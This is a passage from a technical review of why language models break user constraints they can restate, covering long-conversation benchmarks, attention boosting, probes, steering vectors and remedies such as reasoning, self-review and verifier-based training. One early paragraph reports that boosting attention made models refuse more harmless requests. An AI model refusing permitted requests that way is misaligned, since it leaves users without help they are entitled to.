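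Xiang tested the fading account more directly. In one version of the experiment, attention to the instruction got a boost that grew with the length of the text, to cancel out the dilution. In another, the boost was constant, with the same average size. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better. In conversations with several turns, both boosts tended to improve compliance, but the growing one did no better than the constant one.

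Too much attention to an instruction also causes problems. Xiang's boost made models echo the instruction in their answers, which would break a ban on a word if the instruction named that word. SpotLight produced incoherent text when its target was extreme. In a test where models had to refuse harmful requests, higher targets also made them refuse more harmless ones. These side effects fit Qi and colleagues' suggestion that a model can focus on constraints at the expense of the task.

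### Following constraints for fifty turns

Studies of long conversations show how compliance changes, whatever the mechanism. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The constraints came from real users' conversations and included making every response snarky and avoiding pronouns. The researchers excluded constraints that models usually satisfy without being asked. A simulated user asked about everyday activities, and a judge checked whether each answer satisfied every active constraint.

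| What the user does | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| Sets one constraint at the start | 26% |
| Sets three constraints at the start | 38% |
| Starts with one constraint and adds two more | 63% |
| Adds and replaces constraints at random | 27% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost at most 12% with a single constraint. With three constraints, given all at once or one by one, its accuracy ended below 60%.

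Some of the decline came from missing text rather than fading attention. When a conversation became too long for a model's context, the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the only statement of the constraint. Dropped messages can't explain the 27% fall in the last row of the table, because there the user had always stated the active constraints within the previous 15 turns.

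The 63% fall also comes partly from moving from one constraint to three. But when the third constraint arrived, accuracy dropped below the level in conversations that started with all three, and stayed there. Distance can't explain this, because the added constraints were more recent. Models may have trouble combining constraints from different messages, or may treat a new constraint as replacing an old one.

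In some conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each change, even after 40 turns, but then often fell faster than it had at the start. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new constraint.

Simple dilution doesn't predict this recovery. In the first table of this section, the constraint's share of attention depends on the total amount of text, not on where the constraint appears, so a constraint from turn 41 would get the same share as one from turn 1. The attention account can explain the recovery only if models also give recent instructions higher scores.

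### Conversations in which compliance barely falls

Other studies find much less decline. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a constraint to follow while the user asked related questions. Averaged over the models, 90.9% of answers at turn 3 both followed the constraint and did the task, compared with 90.0% at turn 12, with no clear trend in between. ComplexIF also found no detectable effect of conversation length.

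Whenever a model failed, Zhu and Yuan also asked it to restate the constraint in a copy of the conversation. The model could still do so in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but without it the share was still 84.4%. Evidently, an inability to retrieve the constraint did not cause most of these failures.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. An answer that followed the constraint but did the task badly also counted as a failure. In a smaller check, Gemini restated the constraint in none of ten conversations, although it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. The paper's results by type of constraint are also inconsistent with its overall results. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores for the five types range from 82.4% to 96.0%, so they can't average 98.4%.

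A follow-up that excluded Gemini used programs to check compliance and ran to turn 50. The six models complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each percentage is based on 72 answers, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is about three answers.

At turn 50, the models restated numerical constraints correctly every time but complied with them in only 79.2% of cases. All five failures involved counting something in the answer. Counting is difficult for models even in a single short answer, so these failures may have little to do with the length of the conversation.

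*Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift can settle at a stable level instead of growing without limit. Zhu and Yuan's flat averages would fit this claim, but SEQUOR's continued decline over 50 turns would not. The two benchmarks use different models and constraints, and SEQUOR includes several small models, so both patterns may be real.

### Distance, turns and competing content

As an ordinary conversation continues, the number of turns grows, the constraint gets further away, and more of the text makes a different kind of answer likely. These changes usually happen together, but some experiments partly separate them.

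*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the input by adding neutral filler while keeping the question and the relevant evidence the same. When the input was 192 tokens long, models attended substantially to the prompt in their last layer, but at 1,446 tokens that attention was close to zero from the start of the answer. Length alone can therefore reduce attention to the prompt, at least in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

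The experiment measured attention in one layer and did not test whether the models followed users' constraints, so it doesn't show that they stopped following instructions at 1,446 tokens, which is only about two pages of text. Marwah and colleagues report that a "fatigue index" predicts repetitive text and worse answers, but the index combines attention with two other signals, so its success doesn't show that attention matters most.

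Distance is also different from total length. When Marwah and colleagues kept the length fixed and moved the evidence, evidence at the front received more attention even though it was furthest from the answer. A model may therefore follow a constraint at the very start of a prompt more reliably than the constraint's distance suggests.

The effect of the number of turns is harder to isolate from that of length, because every turn adds text. Li and colleagues saw sharp drops in attention between answers, which suggests that a new message from the user reduces attention more than the same amount of the model's own writing. But a user's message differs from the model's text in content as well as in who wrote it, and the evidence comes from a single attention head.

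The case for competing content is stronger, since it can reduce compliance long before distance becomes a plausible cause. In DriftBench, most of Flash-Lite's decline came with the first request for a change, in conversations that filled only a small part of its context. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, a single contrary answer halved some models' compliance. *Drift No More?* describes a four-turn conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit in turns 2 and 3 as conflicting style requests accumulated, then complied again after a reminder in turn 4.

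SEQUOR's replaced constraints show that competing content doesn't always make a model break a constraint either. When a new constraint arrives at turn 41, the conversation already contains 40 answers written without it, yet accuracy is as high as on the first turn. A new instruction may make it clear that the old pattern no longer applies, and this effect may weaken as later messages cover other topics.

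A cleaner experiment would place the same constraint before equal amounts of neutral text, compliant answers and contrary answers, and present each as one message or as twenty. If compliance fell equally in all six conditions, distance from the constraint would be the likely cause. If it fell only after contrary answers, fading attention would be a poor explanation, although raising attention to the constraint might still help.

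## What a model's internal states show before and during a violation

Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on, but not what it computes from them, so researchers examine the activations. If activations differ between answers that comply and answers that don't, they could be used to predict a violation before the model starts writing. They could also help explain why a model breaks a constraint it can restate. The constraint may be missing from the activations that produce the answer, or it may be present but fail to control the output.

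### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe. It takes the vector *h* from one layer at one token and computes

p(compliance) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's curve for forbidden words. Researchers run the model on many prompts, store *h* each time, and label each run by whether the output complied. They choose *w* and *b* to fit some of the runs and test the probe on the others. To look for an early warning, they take *h* from the end of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request but written nothing.

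Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen compliant run a higher score than a randomly chosen violation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Suppose two compliant runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two violations score 0.6 and 0.2. The compliant run has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

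A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison with simpler predictors. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, and used probes to predict which of the five a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. But always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, because the model nearly always left out heavy cream and usually included garlic. Asking the model which ingredients it would use was right 87.8% of the time, more often than any probe. It is also unclear which version of the model these figures describe, since a model that leaves out garlic only 19% of the time is not following the ban.

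In the same study, trained models followed a rule they rarely stated, which is the reverse of the usual gap. Training raised the share of dishes with none of the five ingredients from 4% to about 90%. But when asked what they would avoid, the trained models named at most 0.16 of the five ingredients on average, down from 0.48 before training. The training prompts had never stated the rule, so the models had no text to copy it from.

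Even a probe that beats every simple predictor shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the model uses the information. Activations may encode the prompt's length, for example, without this affecting what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

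### Can a probe predict a violation?

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) gave early evidence that a model's internal states can show whether it is following a constraint. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks, such as a résumé or a joke about programmers, with five types of constraint. The model had to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, repeat a word a minimum number of times, include a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact phrase. Each prompt had one type of constraint, and a program checked the answer. The researchers trained probes on 70 of the tasks and tested them on the other 30. In a separate test, they trained probes on four types of constraint and tested them on the fifth.

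| Model | New tasks, before writing | New tasks, halfway through the answer | New tasks, end of the answer | New constraint type, before writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues suggested, based on these AUROCs, that a model may "know" whether it will comply before it starts to write. This claim is limited because the probes did little better than guessing on a type of constraint they weren't trained on, as the last column shows. Training on more types didn't help. With 23 types and 20 tasks for each, the average AUROC before writing was between 0.44 and 0.57.

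The probes may have scored well on new tasks just by recognising the type of constraint in the prompt. The models followed some types far more often than others. Llama-2-chat 7B included the required keywords 79% of the time but avoided the forbidden ones only 19% of the time. If the researchers pooled the five types when they trained and scored the probes, as their description suggests, recognising the type could be enough for a good score. Predicting compliance from each type's success rate alone would give AUROCs of about 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91 for the four models, slightly better than every probe.

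This would explain why the probes failed on new types of constraint and scored poorly halfway through an answer. Some violations have already happened by then, so a real signal of compliance should be getting stronger. But the model's state at an ordinary word in the middle of a résumé may contain little about the type of constraint.

Like the probes that seemed to predict an answer's length, these probes may show only that the model has read the constraint. A better test would be to train and score a separate probe for each type of constraint, so that no probe could use the type to make its predictions.

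Studies of other tasks make it plausible, but not certain, that a model's hidden states signal a violation before the model starts writing. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model's own code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But the probe may be detecting how hard the problem is rather than anything about the coming answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict tokens further ahead and found a planning signal only in specific tasks, such as choosing a rhyme, and not in general text. If that also holds for constraints, an early signal might exist for a required last sentence but not for a forbidden word the model uses by accident 300 tokens later.

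### Probing models while they read fixed answers

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict the early-signal result. The researchers probed Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on nine kinds of request, including word counts, JSON, forbidden words, topic and formality. Between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, the probes were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. During the answer, accuracy rose to 85–95%, peaking at the token that ends it. The researchers conclude that models monitor compliance while they write rather than planning it in advance.

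However, the researchers recorded the activations while the models were reading these answers, not writing them. Each model read a prompt followed by an answer from a fixed set. Some answers came from existing collections, and others had been written earlier by four language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For the failures, the researchers used good answers to a different version of the same request. For example, a correct 20-word sentence served as the failed answer to a request for five words.

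With this design, no probe could have predicted compliance before the answer. A transformer's state at the end of the prompt depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it is the same whichever answer the researchers attach. They attached compliant and non-compliant answers about equally often, so the state contained no information about which would follow. The chance-level result therefore doesn't show that models lack an early signal when they write their own answers, and it doesn't conflict with Heo and colleagues' result.

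Calling this "monitoring" also overstates the evidence. The experiment shows that a model's activations reflect a mismatch between a request and a text it is reading. That resembles recognising a violation in a finished text, which is a different ability from noticing one's own mistake while writing. The failures in the experiment were also blatant, whereas the violation in a real answer may be a single word, or a missing last sentence that nobody could detect halfway through. This may partly explain why accuracy was so high in the middle of these answers and so low in the middle of real ones.

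The evidence against a general compliance signal is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what happens before the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara compared probes trained for one kind of request with a general probe trained on all nine. Averaged over layers and token positions, the general probe was 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the specialised ones, depending on the model. To remove the information used by the probe for one kind of request, they also repeatedly trained a probe and deleted the direction it used from the activations until accuracy fell below 55%. This usually had little effect on the accuracy of probes for other requests.

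Some of the directions may have little to do with constraints. In Qwen, they often responded more strongly to ordinary text with no instruction than to either successful or failed answers. In Llama, the largest of the three models, most responded only weakly to such text. To detect violations from a model's internal states, a developer would probably need a separate probe for each type of constraint and would have to check each one on the model's own mistakes.

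### Steering a model towards compliance

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects the output. The researcher chooses a direction *u* and a strength *c*, then adds *cu* to the activations while the model writes. If this raises compliance more than random directions do, something in *u* must affect the model's later computation. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

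Heo and colleagues steered models along the direction their probes identified. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral, while steering in random directions lowered it by 2 to 8 points. Steering in the opposite direction lowered compliance only two or three points more than steering in a random one. They fitted the probes on the same prompts they then steered, but report only slightly worse results with separate prompts. They also steered at the last layer, where no later layer can process the change. This works much like raising the scores of certain words by a fixed amount, so it is weak evidence that the model uses an internal prediction of its own compliance.

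Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate vector for each constraint. They took *N* requests, with and without the constraint, and averaged the difference in the model's state at the end of the prompt:

*v* = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ with constraint − *h*ᵢ without)

They then steered the models by adding a scaled version of *v* at one layer, at every token. When the prompt didn't mention a format constraint, such as JSON or all-lowercase text, four small models complied with it about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% with steering. The vectors therefore contain something the models can use.

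Without steering, the models followed format rules stated in the prompt between 60% and 90% of the time. Steering clearly improved compliance in two of the four models, though only Phi-3's gain was statistically significant. So at least Phi-3 sometimes broke rules that were in its prompt and that it could follow when steered. In SpotLight, raising attention to the instructions had a similar effect.

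The researchers used a "be brief" vector to control length. One request for a film plot produced 324 words without steering, 81 at a steering strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. The vector also helped when the prompt set a maximum of one to five sentences. Like Llama-3's good record on maximum lengths, this result reflects a general push towards short answers and doesn't show that the model counts any better.

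Adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely. This resembles priming, although written bans usually lower a word's probability. The vector captures the model's state at the end of the prompt, perhaps long before the word would come up, so it may represent the word without the suppression that comes later. Stolfo and colleagues got the intended effect by instead subtracting a vector for including the word. In one example, when asked for the steps of a procedure without the word "step", the model normally wrote "By following these steps", but with steering it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

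Steering is still far less reliable than a written instruction. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six steering methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 200 questions that didn't mention the constraint, so steering alone had to impose it. To count as a success, an answer had to follow the constraint, be coherent and address the question. Averaged over five constraints, the best method for each model succeeded 28.0–39.3% of the time, compared with 89.9–95.6% for writing the constraint in the prompt. The table shows the success rate of the best steering method for each constraint and model.

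| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Written instruction, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 89.5% | 82.5% | 89% | 88.5–97.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 71% | 29% | 13% | 86–94% |
| No commas | 31% | 33% | 63.5% | 91–95% |
| End with a question | 15.5% | 3.5% | 6% | 89–94% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.5–97.5% |

Even these figures overstate how well steering works, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength on the same 200 questions. Qwen ended with a question 16% of the time without steering, so steering did not help there. The pattern makes sense if a vector mostly applies the same push at every token. Lowercase text needs the same push throughout, whereas a fixed last sentence needs particular words in a particular order, and only at the end. Stolfo and colleagues also had trouble with required endings, which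 they attribute to averaging over prompts that each asked for a different sentence.

A probe that detects a constraint perfectly may not reveal what makes the model follow it. In Qwen3-8B, probes on 650 of the 1,152 attention heads identified without error which of 40 prompts contained the "Hope this helps!" instruction. Yet steering 48 of the most accurate heads never made the model produce the sentence. Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes may have relied on superficial differences in the prompts' wording.

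Qwen added the sentence 97.5% of the time when given the written instruction, so this information must reach the answer somehow, and the steering vector was just a poor substitute for the instruction. The benchmark can't show whether steering would repair violations of a stated rule, because it never combined steering with the written instruction.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

A medical study reports a much larger gap between a model's internal states and its answers, although it tested the model's judgement rather than whether it followed a user's constraint. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had classified as hazardous. The model had to judge whether each case contained a hazard and recommend what to do. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless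 cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%).

The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one is an AUROC and the other is the share of hazards found. The 45.1% also depends on a keyword search that recognised "call your doctor" but could miss advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the figure to 72.9%.

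The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 6% of those were hazardous. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe reached 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much with the text, so vocabulary probably explains much of its success. The probe had also learned what counts as a hazard from the doctors' labels, while the model had been given no such definition.

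Some gap probably remains, because the model still missed 39 hazards under the refined search. Basu and colleagues tried to close the gap with four methods, one of which they applied to Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through readable medical concepts. They used the original keyword search for these tests.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
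| Setting medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B had about the same effect as changing the relevant ones. The sparse autoencoder had found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed nothing. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Since random features had no effect either, the intervention may also have been too weak to show whether the hazard features matter.

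The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's state, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At low strength, neither had any net benefit. At half its highest strength, the steering vector had a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction corrected 3 missed hazards and lost 9 correct detections, so the vector's direction does seem to influence the answer. However, the comparison covers only hazardous cases, and steering might also have caused more false alarms. Even at the highest strength, 60 of the 79 missed hazards remained undetected.

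## Whether reminders, reasoning, checking and training close the gap

Few users can steer a model's activations, but they can repeat a rule, ask for a plan, let the model reason, have it check its answer, or try again. Developers can also train the model. Each remedy tests an explanation of why models break rules they can restate. A reminder should help if the model forgets the rule, planning should help if its writing is disorganised, and another attempt should help if the failure was due to chance. Training that rewards compliance should help if the rule is available to the model but has too little influence on what it writes.

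In Mittal's study, a closing reminder raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points on average. In DriftBench, revisiting the brief clearly helped some models but hardly changed others. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models break constraints, especially since the models in DriftBench could restate nearly all of them without a reminder.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies for long lists of constraints, each on three models. One was to tell Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing. In the control, the models had the same token budget but no instruction to plan. Planning made no consistent difference. At eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint pass rate was 64% in both conditions.

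Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the instruction to plan every time. But Claude and DeepSeek already wrote a lot of working text in this benchmark, so an extra plan may have added little. The result is evidence, mainly for models that already reason, that disorganisation does not explain the broken constraints.

In the self-correction test, each model had to check and revise its own answer. The all-constraints pass rate did not change for Claude, rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's first attempts often ran out of tokens or lacked the required answer tags, so part of its gain may come from having a second chance to produce a complete, tagged answer. Claude had room to improve, since about half of its answers in the main test broke at least one constraint.

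The last remedy was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them satisfied every constraint. If attempts were independent, five of them would raise a 33% pass rate to 86.5%. On that assumption, the largest gains for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick would have been 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24. The five answers were almost always different texts, but Vasileva concludes that the models repeat the same failure.

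A simpler reading is that some prompts are much harder than others. Five independent attempts can raise the average pass rate by at most 53.5 points over a single attempt. The predictions are so close to this maximum that they were apparently calculated with one pass rate for all prompts with the same number of constraints. But a model that always passes a third of the prompts and always fails the rest has the same 33% average as one that passes each prompt a third of the time, and it gains nothing from retrying. The shortfall therefore shows that success depends heavily on the prompt, but not that a model makes the same mistake each time.

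Chance still matters, since 22 points is a large gain. But a user benefits only if something can pick out the compliant answer, which is easy when the constraint is a word count and hard when it is a persona.

### Does it help to reason first?

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step lowered their IFEval scores in 13 of 14 cases, even though drafting and counting before answering should help with constraints. The table shows per-constraint pass rates for some of the models. Its last two columns show the rates with two remedies. In one, the model reviews its reasoning and answer and may revise them. In the other, a separate classifier decides for each prompt whether the model should reason.

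| Model | Plain answer | Step by step | With self-review | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 34.9% | 47.5% |

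The researchers recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but they compare it with step-by-step answers. It scored higher than plain answers for only 3 of 13 models, so for the other 10, not asking for reasoning worked at least as well. This comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier's scores come from half of the prompts. Self-review beat plain answers for 7 of the 13 models, but it seems to need a fairly capable model and simple rules. On ComplexBench, where constraints depend on one another, self-review lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models.

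When the researchers read the answers, they found that reasoning helped models meet constraints such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one, such as a comment after a required last phrase or English in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

Reasoning did less harm in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its built-in reasoning and 90.6% without it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, though those two models also differ in other ways.

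Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in newer models while keeping the weights and the user's request the same. In five Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered the all-constraints pass rate on IFEval by 0.6 to 3.5 points. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, it left the rate unchanged or raised it by up to 3.3 points. Although the average changes were small, 10% to 24% of prompts switched between passing and failing. Some of this may be noise, because even a trivial change to a prompt can change whether a borderline answer passes.

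Reasoning helped with rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the text, such as word counts and letter frequencies, but hurt with exact-form rules, which one stray token can break, such as a ban on commas or an exact last phrase. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models is partly a product of the grouping. But the same groups also showed the split in all four Hunyuan models, where scores rose 11 to 20 points on counting and coordination rules and fell 5 to 10 on exact-form rules.

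The gains may come from models using their written reasoning to count. Much of the loss seems to come from longer answers, which give models more chances to break a rule. For Qwen3, the loss from reasoning on exact-form rules was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 among answers of similar length.

Mentioning a rule in the reasoning hardly predicted compliance. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score each passage of the reasoning for relevance to the constraint, and kept the highest score. One passage that repeats the rule is probably enough for a high score, so this is close to a test of restatement. For counting and coordination rules, the correlation between this score and compliance was only 0.02. The average score was highest for the 39 cases in which the model complied without reasoning and failed with it. Thinking about a rule evidently did not guarantee following it, though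 the score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Senthil Kumar used activation patching on cases where only one of the two modes complied, copying activations from the compliant run into the other while the model was reading the prompt. At least one patch restored compliance in 52% of 156 cases with exact-form rules, but in only 31% of 59 cases with counting and coordination rules. The lower figure suggests that part of the benefit for counting comes from the text the model writes while reasoning, which the patch doesn't supply.

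Reasoning may also help less with very long lists of constraints. Purpura and colleagues found that compliance fell in nearly all models beyond 15 constraints, and fell more sharply in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3.

### Complying at the cost of the facts

Reasoning can have a much larger effect when a rule excludes the most familiar answers. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The best-known papers in these fields often appeared at conferences, so asking for journal articles ruled many of them out. The prompt required every field of each reference, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation. Twenty students looked up the references, and Niimi checked their results.

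| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper or preprint | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper with a false journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The first row shows open violations. In the second, the model takes a conference paper or preprint and presents it as a journal article. With reasoning, for example, a model moved the Autoformer paper from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up an issue number and pages. Such errors are harder to spot than a plain violation, because the title and authors are real. (The share of invented papers for GPT-5.2 without reasoning follows the paper's count of 20 in 250, though one of its tables gives 8.8%.)

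Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace open violations with distortions. The last row, which follows from the other three, supports a more favourable view. For GPT-5.2, open violations fell by 61.6 points while false journals and invented papers together rose by 8.8, so most of the improvement was real. Gemini's result was worse. Its open violations fell by 40 points, while false journals and invented papers rose by 12. The share of its references that were accurate in every detail, whether or not they followed the rule, also fell from 63% to 49%.

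GPT-5.2 could evidently name many real journal articles, but without reasoning it usually didn't. This fits the account in which a rule competes with habit, because the famous conference papers are the obvious answer and reasoning gives the model a chance to reject them. The prompt may have contributed to the distortions, since it didn't let the model say that it knew fewer than ten suitable articles. Niimi recommends allowing that answer but did not test whether doing so reduces the errors.

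### When a program reports the violation

A model that checks its own work can overlook a mistake. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a program check every step and tell the model what it had done wrong. The benchmark has 200 tasks in which a model uses tools to answer questions. Each task has an average of seven types of constraint, such as a limit on tool calls, a required order of steps, or a format for the final answer.

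None of nine recent models solved as many as 20% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. The failures include wrong answers as well as violations, but every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. Reasoning raised the share of tasks solved without a violation for seven of the nine models, usually by less than three percentage points. The share fell from 15.5% to 14.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.7% to 7.7% for Kimi K2.5.

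As in Senthil Kumar's experiment, reasoning reduced some errors and increased others. When GPT-5.1 reasoned, it broke limits on particular tools less often but exceeded the overall limit on tool calls more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of individual tools more carefully but also explored more.

Feedback helped some models far more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations, the most of any model, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. Counting corrected violations as compliance raises the share of tasks Claude solved with reasoning from 14.8% to 34.2%. GPT-5.2 initially broke fewer rules but was worse at correcting its violations, so its score rose only from 18.2% to 24.5%.

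Part of the problem is therefore that models fail to detect violations, and precise feedback can fix that part. The remaining failures are harder to interpret. A model that breaks a rule again after being told exactly which rule it broke doesn't lack information about the rule. But some violations, such as using up the permitted number of steps, leave little chance to correct them.

### Working out the right action and taking another

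Some models reach the right conclusion in their reasoning and then don't act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with a simple game. A model faces several buttons with unknown average payouts and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button *a* a score and presses the one with the highest. One common form of the score is

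average payout of *a* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ₐ)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n*ₐ is how often the player has pressed *a*. The second term favours buttons with few presses, and an untried button always comes first.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, according to the results section, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, meaning the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

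By these definitions, the greedy choice can be wrong only if the right button is one the model hasn't tried. So in most of the errors, the model calculates that it should press an untried button and then presses one it has already tried. Hermes-4 made a similar error when it reasoned that it should write "USA" and then wrote "EU". In both cases the correct conclusion was in the model's own recent text, so neither forgetting nor a long context can explain the errors.

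Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The model wrote its reasoning, pressed a button and received the payout as a reward, with a penalty if its output lacked a valid action in the required format. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 earned more, and the smaller one also tried 12% more of the buttons. When the history contained only a few repeats of one button, the smaller model's tendency to copy the most frequent choice fell from 70% to 35%.

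The paper reports that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap in Gemma 2 27B but trained only the two smaller models. Their better play could also come from better reasoning. A more direct clue is that Gemma 2 27B played almost as well as the algorithm when the model had to try every button first, which removed the situation where it usually went wrong.

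### Training with a verifier as the reward

Reinforcement learning suits constraints that a program can check, because the verifier can supply the reward. In the simplest version, the reward for a text with *n* constraints is

*r* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the text satisfies constraint *i* and 0 otherwise. The 41-word description of the French capital, which satisfied two of three constraints, would earn 0.67. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

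advantage of answer *j* = (*r*ⱼ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in other answers less likely. The reward depends on the finished text, so a model can learn to avoid early choices that make a later violation likely, such as announcing seven reasons under a 50-word limit. The idealised writer in the length section had to estimate that risk.

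Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in this way and built IFBench to test whether the skill carries over to new rules. The training used IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which are among IFBench's 58. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

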